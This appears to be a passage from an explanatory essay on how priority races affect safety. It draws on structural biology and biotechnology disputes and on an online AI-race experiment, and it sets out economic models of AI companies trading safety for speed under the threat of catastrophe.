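The model shows how such beliefs could lead people to rush a good deal over a modest loss that they think is large. Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein, will spend as long on it, and may have started at any time up to a year earlier or later. Each extra month of work then lowers a scientist's chance of winning by about four percentage points. If the winner gets 56 per cent of the credit, as in the real races, the extra month lowers the credit the scientist can expect by about 1 per cent. If the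 winner gets 71 per cent, as the surveyed scientists imagined, it lowers it by about 3.5 per cent. A scientist with accurate beliefs would keep working until another month improved the structure by less than 1 per cent, while one with the typical beliefs would stop once the improvement fell below 3.5 per cent.

Their fear is partly justified. Scientists who lost a race received about 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer. Some respondents may also have been thinking of rivals whose work only overlapped with theirs, cases that would not show up in the archive. Nobody has tested whether telling scientists the real odds would slow them down.

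### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in which the prize was money. They paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe one, which took them one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more points that round. Players earned 1 point each if both moved safely and 2 each if both moved unsafely. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

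Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had moved unsafely half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The table shows how much each player could expect to earn in a nine-round game if both always moved safely or both always moved unsafely, and how often people actually moved unsafely after the first round.

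| Maximum risk | Points if both always safe | Points if both always unsafe | Actual share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict how often those people made unsafe moves, but it did not.

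The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Unsafe moves were more common in that group, but its members also came from a different mix of countries, and the difference in unsafe moves was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for this and other factors.

The researchers looked for the other patterns after their planned tests had failed, so these findings are more likely to be flukes. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. In the kind of analysis the researchers had planned, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

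The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were behind were more likely to move unsafely, but only if both players had just moved safely. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just moved unsafely, the estimate was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to move unsafely again.

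Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to racing. The unsafe move paid better in every round, and some people would probably have chosen it even without a rival.

### What carries over to AI companies

Hill and Stein would expect similar results in other fields if people agree in advance on which problems matter, losing carries a significant penalty, and quality comes from steady effort rather than sudden breakthroughs. AI companies seem to meet all three conditions at least in part. Everyone knows which mathematical problems and benchmarks are famous, and testing a system for safety is mostly steady work.

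Losing a race may hurt a team more in mathematics than in structural biology. A second team's structure helps confirm the first, and Hill and Stein suggest that the runner-up might therefore get more attention than it would in a more theoretical field such as pure mathematics. Reputation might matter too. If credit in AI works as it does among structural biologists, a famous company that comes second to a start-up could still get most of the attention, so it would have less to fear from losing than the start-up would.

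The size of the effect in structural biology is much harder to apply to AI companies. Structural biologists rushed even though they get credit for the structure itself and anyone can look up the quality score that software gives it. Readers can't tell from a proof how well an AI company tested the model that produced it, so the company may risk less embarrassment by cutting back on those tests. But unlike most small laboratories, a company also has customers, lawyers and safety staff who may object to shortcuts.

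The experiment provides even less evidence about the size of the effect. Its participants played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes and had no employees, regulators or reputations to consider, so we can't conclude that AI companies will cut corners 56 per cent of the time. The finding most likely to apply to them is that people respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, but testing this would require a larger experiment designed for that purpose.

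Biologists could also fix a bad structure, even if it took years and cost as much as starting again. An AI company can often fix a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or undo an attack that someone has carried out with it.

Neither the protein studies nor the experiment measured harm to outsiders. Hurried protein structures mainly hurt other scientists and the people who fund them. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players bore all of the damage (*s* was 1 in the first section's sum). They still moved unsafely more than half the time, even when they could lose nearly everything they had won. The experiment was not designed to test whether they would have been more or less reckless with somebody else's money.

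## Did priority disputes make biotechnology more dangerous?

When biologists cut corners, they can endanger patients, people who receive donated blood, or anyone living near the laboratory, none of whom share the reward for being first. Court rulings, inquiry reports and testimony from five well-known biotechnology cases help show what the competitors wanted and how much care they took.

Priority disputes in biotechnology mostly led to expense and lost goodwill. One team broke a federal safety rule during a race, though nobody is known to have been harmed. The gravest danger to outsiders came from a delay rather than a rush, and the scientist who ran the most reckless experiment had no close rival, as far as the public record shows.

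| Case | Reward for being first | Loss of care | Who bore the risk | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin gene, 1977 | Acclaim, a patent, company money | A team used an uncertified plasmid | Laboratory staff and the public | A court ruling in 1997 |
| HIV and its blood test, 1980s | Acclaim and royalties | None proven in the research, but France was slow to license a rival's test | People receiving blood | A settlement in 1987, though the quarrel resumed |
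| Human genome, 1998–2000 | Acclaim, and a data business for one side | The public project released a rougher draft | Scientists using the data | A truce in June 2000 |
| CRISPR patents | Acclaim and licence fees | None apparent in the patent rulings | Mainly the parties and their licensees | Still unsettled in April 2026 |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Fame | A team forged its ethics approval | The children | Prison sentences |

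### The uncertified plasmid

In early 1977 at least three groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard and the City of Hope hospital in California, were competing to clone the insulin gene by getting bacteria to copy it. Bacteria carrying the human gene might make human insulin for people with diabetes, who depended on animal insulin and often had allergic reactions to it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan describes scientists working around the clock as such races neared their end. The committee overseeing the safety of their experiments met four times a year.

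That committee advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In 1976 the NIH had issued guidelines for work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. Scientists with NIH funding could put mammalian genes only into plasmids (rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria) that the NIH had certified. In January 1977 the committee provisionally approved a promising new plasmid, pBR322, but wanted more data before the NIH director certified it. News of the approval reached Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF, through a chain of phone calls. He started work with the plasmid, apparently unaware that approval and certification were different.

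Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the existing ones, and in early March they confirmed that they had cloned the rat insulin gene. It was the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and in May the team announced that it had cloned the gene using pMB9.

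A federal judge rejected much of this account in 1995, in a patent case between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. William Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the two UCSF laboratories, testified that they had got rid of all the cloned DNA. But in March 1977 they had sent each other identical registered letters admitting they were keeping it. The judge found that the results in the team's published paper and patent application came from pBR322. Lilly's expert on this point was Walter Gilbert, who had led the competing group at Harvard. The dates fit this finding, since the first cloning took about six weeks and the team submitted its paper only three weeks after pMB9 became available. However, repeating an experiment is often quicker than doing it the first time.

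The scientists also had commercial interests. Goodman contacted Lilly a week after the team confirmed its success, and within days he was also negotiating with Genentech, a biotechnology start-up. His notes of one call to Genentech read "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge decided that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results, contrary to what Rutter had told a Senate subcommittee. Finishing first would bring both credit and money, so the case cannot show whether either incentive alone would have been enough.

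The physical danger turned out to be slight. The designers of pBR322 expected it to pass between bacteria less easily than older plasmids, and tests in May 1977 supported this. Cook-Deegan concludes that the forbidden experiments were technically safer than the permitted ones. But the team did not have those test results in February, and it relied on its own judgement about a risk that other people would share.

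The silence about the plasmid may have mattered more. Rutter told an NIH deputy director about it by phone. He later testified that he meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Neither he nor Goodman told the university's biosafety committee, whose chairman heard rumours from a technician. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines apparently found out in September, when a reporter from *Science* rang to ask about it. Congress had spent the months before that debating whether scientists could regulate themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have produced a much stricter law if it had come out in the spring, though he thinks such a law would have been a mistake.

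The judge in the patent case ruled that the university could not enforce its patent, partly because it might not have been first to apply if it had followed the rules that bound its competitors. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that decision in *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). The appeals judges accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322, but they called the argument about lost priority "unfounded speculation" and held that a patent examiner would not have cared about the NIH guidelines. On that reasoning, a team that breaks a safety rule to get ahead can keep its patent.

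The university lost the case anyway. It had applied for rights over human insulin DNA when its scientists had worked out only the rat version, and the court held that it could not claim DNA it had not described. The court penalized the university for claiming too much too early but imposed no penalty over the plasmid.

### A quarrel over HIV, and a delayed blood test

Luc Montagnier's team at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and Robert Gallo's at the US National Cancer Institute both claimed credit for discovering the virus that causes AIDS. The discovery led to a blood test, so the winner stood to gain prestige and royalties from testing worldwide, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., France Settle AIDS Test Dispute* explained. The Pasteur Institute sued the US government in December 1985 over Gallo's patent on a test. The institute eventually brought four legal actions, including a claim for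 $200 million, according to *The French/American Dispute*, part of a report by congressional staff.

The two sides settled in March 1987, agreeing to share the patent and give 80 per cent of the royalties to a research foundation. *The Settlement (And Thereafter)*, from the same staff report, recounts that Gallo and Montagnier also agreed to call themselves "co-discoverers" and wrote a joint history of the research. But when US officials later dropped misconduct charges against Gallo, French scientists again demanded full credit and all the royalties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Charges Against AIDS Pioneer*.

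Investigators looked hard for carelessness or dishonesty in Gallo's laboratory. They concluded that Mikulas Popovic, one of its scientists, had falsified a sentence and seven data points in a 1984 paper. An HHS Departmental Appeals Board panel heard evidence for 12 days and found no proof of misconduct (*Mikulas Popvic, M.D, DAB No. 1446*, 1993). The panel thought the disputed wording was merely ambiguous, and noted that Popovic had limited English and that other people had heavily edited what he wrote. None of the disputed material affected the paper's main conclusions.

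Popovic's paper also described a way to grow the virus continuously, which scientists needed to develop the blood test. An earlier test meant less risk for people who depended on donated blood, so any haste in this race could have saved lives.

The danger to the public arose when French officials were deciding whether to license an American test. Feldman reports in *French Litigation over HIV and Blood* that the US company Abbott applied for a licence on 11 February 1985. French authorities approved a test from the French company Diagnostics Pasteur on 21 June but did not approve Abbott's until 25 July. Feldman writes that the officials doubted the accuracy of Abbott's test, wanted to preserve a market for the French one, and were still shaken by the quarrel between Gallo and Montagnier.

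France made testing of donated blood compulsory on 1 August. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that hundreds of people had received contaminated blood or blood products by then. Many of them would have done so before any test was available.

A special court acquitted the former prime minister, Laurent Fabius, and two of his ministers of holding up testing to help a French company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict in French AIDS Trial Leaves Many Outraged*. It convicted one of the ministers, Edmond Hervé, of other failings, such as not ordering untreated stocks destroyed. The Irish Times' *Fabius denies putting commerce before lives* describes an April 1985 memo to Fabius, mainly about the Pasteur test's commercial prospects if France made testing compulsory. Fabius wrote in the margin that he was in favour and that his staff should "prepare things discreetly". *French Supreme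 Court Ends Tainted Blood Saga* (2003) reports the end of the case against a further group of officials and advisers, whom prosecutors had accused of keeping Abbott's test off the market.

If national rivalry did delay the test, it put people at risk by holding back a competing product. The officials also had a commercial motive that did not depend on the priority dispute between Gallo and Montagnier. The dispute may have made them warier of an American product, but there is little evidence about how much difference that made.

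### A rougher genome and a long patent fight

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read all of human DNA, had little competition until 1998. That year the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would finish sooner. The public project then moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003. It also promised a "working draft" of moderate precision by 2001, although its scientists had previously refused to release data until the quality was high.

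Francis Collins, who led the public project, said users had told him they did not need so much accuracy for many purposes. But an official at the US genome institute admitted in Time's *Racing To Map Our DNA* that the change would not have happened without Celera's announcement. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres, also cited Celera and better machines as reasons for the acceleration.

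This is unusually direct evidence that a rival made scientists hurry and accept lower quality. The consequences were mild because the public project clearly labelled its draft as a draft and later finished the sequence. Biologists who wanted a rough sequence got one years earlier. The geneticist Maynard Olson said in Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998) that Celera might serve biologists' immediate needs better than the original plan, but he warned against giving too much weight to such a short-lived benefit. Critics also objected that Celera would release data quarterly, while the public project did so daily. The competitors announced their results together in June 2000 under what Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* called an "uneasy truce".

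The dispute over CRISPR, a method of editing genes, has lasted much longer. Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it. Their universities have spent over a decade contesting US patent rights with the Broad Institute, a research centre linked to Harvard and MIT. The two sides disagree about who first invented a way to use CRISPR in eukaryotic cells, the kind that animals and plants have. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Circuit CRISPR Patent Remand Ignites ‘Conception’ Debate* (2025) describes the stakes as both credit and lucrative rights.

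Both sides applied for patents before the United States changed its law, so under the older rule the patent goes to whoever invented first, as the law firm Lerner David explains in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad’s Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. To win, Doudna and Charpentier's side has to prove that its scientists conceived the invention before the Broad's scientists made it work. The patent office's appeal board ruled for the Broad in 2022. In May 2025 an appeals court told the board to reconsider, because it had wrongly required the inventors to know that their idea would work. According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025), the correct test is whether they had a "definite and permanent idea" that a skilled person could carry out without extensive experiments.

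The board applied that test and ruled for the Broad again on 26 March 2026. Related cases involving two other companies, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, were still on hold in late April. At that time, the law firm Wilson Sonsini thought it could take several more years to settle who owns the rights (*PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute*, 2026).

These rulings depend on who had which idea and when. Nothing in them suggests that either side took risks with anyone's safety, and a legal dispute in 2026 cannot have sped up experiments done in 2012. The case also shows that scientific and legal priority can go to different sides, since the Nobel committee honoured one and the patent board has favoured the other.

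### Fame without a known rival

In November 2018, just before an international meeting on genome editing in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui had used CRISPR on human embryos. GEN's *CRISPR babies researcher He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison* reports that twin girls had been born the month before and that a third baby followed. He had altered the gene for a receptor that HIV uses, hoping to make the children immune to the virus. The children could not consent, and any unintended changes might pass to their own children.

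A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court found that his team had forged an ethics certificate and knowingly broken national rules, according to Kazinform's *Three jailed in China’s ‘gene-edited babies’ trial*.

The evidence that He Jiankui wanted to be first is weaker than his reputation suggests. He announced the babies as the world's first, and Times Higher Education's *Researcher behind ‘gene-edited babies’ given prison sentence* (2019) quotes the judges' conclusion that the defendants had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". But the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reported that the defendants pleaded guilty and the court kept the public out, so outsiders cannot check what the judges knew about his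 motives.

Wanting the fame of being first is also not the same as racing, and the reports of the verdict mention no rival who might have done the experiment sooner. He may have worried about one, since many laboratories could use CRISPR. He may also have expected that regulators would never approve the experiment, which would have given him a reason to hide it even without competition.

Concern about rivals is better documented in an older scandal. In 1979 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the university's ethics committee for permission to use altered genes to treat patients. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. The university let him exclude direct competitors as reviewers, but all four experts it consulted still thought the experiment was premature.

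In July 1980 Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy without waiting for the committee's decision. He told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, then used it. The committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Both patients lived for more than a decade, helped by other treatments. Cline lost his post as department chairman and several grants. He maintained that he had acted in the patients' interests. Cook-Deegan doubts this and concludes that "scientific priority and fame are powerfully seductive", but he does not claim to have proved that they motivated Cline.

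### When competitors held back

In 1974, biologists in one of the most competitive fields of science agreed to stop some of their experiments before anyone had been hurt. Three years earlier, Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, had described a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread dangerous genes. He phoned Berg, who dropped the experiment.

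The first researcher to show this kind of caution can lose out to others who go ahead. Mertz also held back from a gene-cloning experiment because of the possible hazards. In 1973 John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, did a similar experiment with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two of the founders of genetic engineering.

In July 1974 Berg and a group of prominent colleagues published a letter asking everyone to pause some experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, it covered only those they thought most dangerous, such as using animal tumour viruses or making bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and Cook-Deegan also knows of no violations. It lasted about seven months, until some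 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. The NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft conditions as interim rules for federally funded research.

The pause worked partly because it applied to every team, so none lost ground to its rivals by stopping. Cook-Deegan compares the scientists to racing drivers who "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag". He doubts they would have accepted a permanent speed limit as readily.

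It also helped that the people asking for the pause were among those with the most to gain from carrying on. Berg's group included four other past or future Nobel prizewinners, so nobody could easily dismiss the letter as a complaint from scientists who were falling behind. If the experiments had created a harmful microbe, the people working with it would probably have been among the first to catch it. Cook-Deegan thinks that fear of this led scientists to observe the pause at first. Later they also understood that a breach could destroy public trust and bring restrictions on all their research.

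By 1977 those conditions had weakened. The hazards looked more speculative, and the scientific and commercial rewards were much closer. The NIH rules also required approval for each plasmid, so a team could be weeks from a famous result and still waiting for one approval. Even then, most scientists seem to have complied, including many at private companies that the rules did not bind. Cook-Deegan counts only two real breaches of the guidelines, by the UCSF team and by Cline, and he thinks there would have been more if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful.

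### What the records leave out

We know about these disputes mostly from lawsuits, official inquiries and journalism. Scientists who wait for permission, or who lose a race because they ran another month of checks, seldom end up in court. A collection of famous disputes will therefore make dangerous racing look more common than it is.

Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard, is one of the few cautious scientists in the record, though he scorned the safety rules and said openly that the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary. In 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement covering his experiments, and the NIH froze his funding for that work for five months while it investigated. The investigators found that his laboratory had followed the rules all along. Few people would have heard about his compliance if the paperwork had not been missing.

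Successful concealment also leaves few records. The university and the NIH investigated the insulin team in 1977, but both missed important facts. Those facts came out in the 1990s because Lilly was fighting over a valuable patent and could force the university to hand over notebooks and private letters. The best-documented cases are therefore likely to involve both credit and money, which makes them poor evidence of what credit does alone. Even the claim that everyone observed the 1974 pause rests only on the absence of reported breaches.

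Hill and Stein largely avoided this problem in their study of protein structures because the public archive they used includes projects whether or not they led to a dispute. Laboratory safety has no comparable archive. The biotechnology cases show how competition can make researchers less careful, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Research on AI companies faces the same difficulty, because the companies argue over credit in public but often don't disclose when they delay a project for safety.

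## What do models of the AI race blame for its speed?

In most of the biotechnology disputes, credit and money went to the same people. A modeller can separate the two by choosing what the winner receives and working out how fast rivals would go. The best-known models of the AI race don't isolate credit in this way. The prize in them is usually profit, or simply the value of having won. But they help show when a prize of any kind would lead developers to race dangerously.

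### Trading safety for speed

An early and influential model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has some level of skill, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ* (mu).
2. Each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its care, finishes first.
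4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's care. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A careless team can therefore beat a more skilful one. A team with a skill of 0.8 and care of 0.2 scores 0.6, while a team with a skill of 1.2 that takes complete care scores 0.2.

A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

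If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, all *n* teams take the same amount of care. A team that takes slightly less improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance when care equals *μ* / (*en*). When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each take half the maximum care, and five teams each take a fifth.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that teams can differ in skill by up to twice as much as they can in care:

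| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because it shows teams when carelessness would help them win. A team that knows it is unskilled can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to take less care to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. If each team knows only its own skill, only the unskilled ones take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner. In that case, when *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

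In all three versions the most skilled team wins. The teams put everybody in danger but finish in the same order as they would have if they had all taken complete care.

Enmity is what a team loses by coming second, as a fraction of what it would lose in a disaster. That fraction would presumably be small for a team that wanted only credit. If it were a hundredth, two teams that knew each other's skill would run about a 1 per cent chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, compared with 67 per cent at full enmity. Even a 1 per cent chance would be alarming if the disaster were global. A race for credit alone would be much more dangerous if the teams expected other people to suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

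### When a small prize is enough

The size of the prize matters less if a slight advantage decides who wins it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger and therefore more likely to win. The loosest restrictions chosen by any player determine the chance of a catastrophe, which would hit everyone.

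Suppose that winning is worth only a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe. If a 10 per cent stronger technology gives a player odds of about 4 to 3 of winning, Polborn's formula gives a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe with two players. If the same advantage gives odds of about 17 to 1, the chance rises to 42 per cent. However small the prize, all the players drop their restrictions entirely if a technological advantage improves the odds of winning enough.

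The player who most wants to win sets the pace for everyone. Once that player loosens its restrictions, the others face the same danger whether or not they keep theirs, but keeping them makes them less likely to win. By this logic, one developer that is unusually eager for recognition could make rivals who care less about it equally reckless.

Polborn also found that catastrophe is most likely with two players, at least when no player values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. In the more decisive of the two contests, going from two players to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42 to 32 per cent. In a larger field, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to make the difference between winning and losing.

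A year later he co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), whose model has nearly the opposite result. It assumes that safety uses up resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, they put more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether breaking up a large developer would make the race safer.

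### Racing towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms, above which a firm races even though it expects to lose from reaching AGI. With fewer firms, it can expect to gain. In an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a firm races despite the expected loss because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

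Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. In a catastrophe, every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the firm that built AGI first gains 100 and the others gain nothing. The firm that builds it first can expect to lose 20, since 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, while a firm that lets a rival build it first can expect to lose 60. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

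This could explain why AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm spares each one from having to keep up with the rest. And it means that a developer's haste isn't good evidence that the developer thinks the prize is worth the danger.

The policy results depend on how many firms are racing. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the firms spend some of the extra on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers can sometimes help, as can a cautious government project that competes with private firms. A firm can also benefit from committing to go slower,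 if its rivals believe it and slow down in response.

Economists disagree about whether the risk of a large enough catastrophe would make firms stop racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which fear of coming second makes players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe would be. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each of two firms wants to stop if and only if the other does. They call this a problem of coordination rather than competition. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, they don't race forever.

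Early in 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. A firm in this position would want that, although its head could also say so without meaning it.

In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. They race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, although hidden capabilities make holding back harder. When the danger is in between, either racing or holding back can last, so the speed of the race depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

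### The price of a month's delay

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to work out how much each cause adds to the speed of the race. Gan's paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later stage less dangerous. Going slowly gives this knowledge more time to build up but also means spending longer with dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three labs have at stake.

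In Gan's model, if the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took those two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes at least this much hazard:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Hazard here means the danger of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff period. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Removing 8.3 per cent of hazard means subtracting 0.083 from that total, which lowers the chance to about 73 per cent.

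The symbols are:

- *N*, the number of labs, which is three.
- *r*, the rate at which labs discount later rewards, which is 0.25 per cent a month.
- *κ* (kappa), the contest sensitivity, which is 0.075. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
- *π*, the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which is a half. If the prize is worth *Π* and each lab's business is worth *B* whether or not it wins, *π* is *Π* / (*Π* + *NB*). Gan assumes that *Π* is three times *B*.

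The hurdle then has three parts:

| Cause | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.50 |
| Total | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.25, or about 8.3 |

Three evenly matched labs each have a 33.3 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 3*B*. If one of them waits a month, its chance falls to about 31.7 per cent, and it loses about 0.05*B* on average. That is 2.5 per cent of the 2*B* it had expected, made up of *B* from its own business and *B* from its one-in-three chance of the prize. Discounting takes off another 0.25 per cent, for a total loss of 2.75 per cent.

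In return, the lab's delay makes a catastrophe less likely. All three labs benefit, but the lab that delays counts only its own third of the benefit, so it will wait only if the total benefit reaches three times 2.75 per cent, or 8.25 per cent.

If a common rule binds all three labs, none of them falls behind by waiting, and the rule's designers count the benefit to all three. Another month of waiting is then worthwhile if it removes just 0.25 per cent of hazard.

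### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan compared the race with a common rule, then removed the contest and the hazard externality one at a time:

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
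| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of that reduction. But if the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages about 65 per cent across the two orders.

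The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Blaming the contest for 91 per cent of the danger would therefore be misleading, because removing either cause would remove most of the danger.

The common rule in this comparison is extreme because it leaves almost no computing power for capability research and nearly quadruples the takeoff period. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months, with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

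One cautious lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule for all three would. If one lab slows to the pace that rule would set, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but the common rule would reduce it by about four times as much.

Gan's result is less encouraging than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose firms respond to a rival's commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize, *Π*. With three labs, the rivals slow down if *Π* is more than three times *B* and speed up if it is less. Gan set *Π* at exactly three times *B*, so a small act of restraint has no effect on the rivals.

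Requiring more safety research also has only a limited effect. When every lab devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5, the racing labs raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent, leaving none to serve customers, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to safety audits but no limit on speed, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

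In the main version of the model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. With two labs, each would devote 11 per cent of its computing power to capability research. With four, the share would rise to 95 per cent, the most the model allows. This version assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given pace. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

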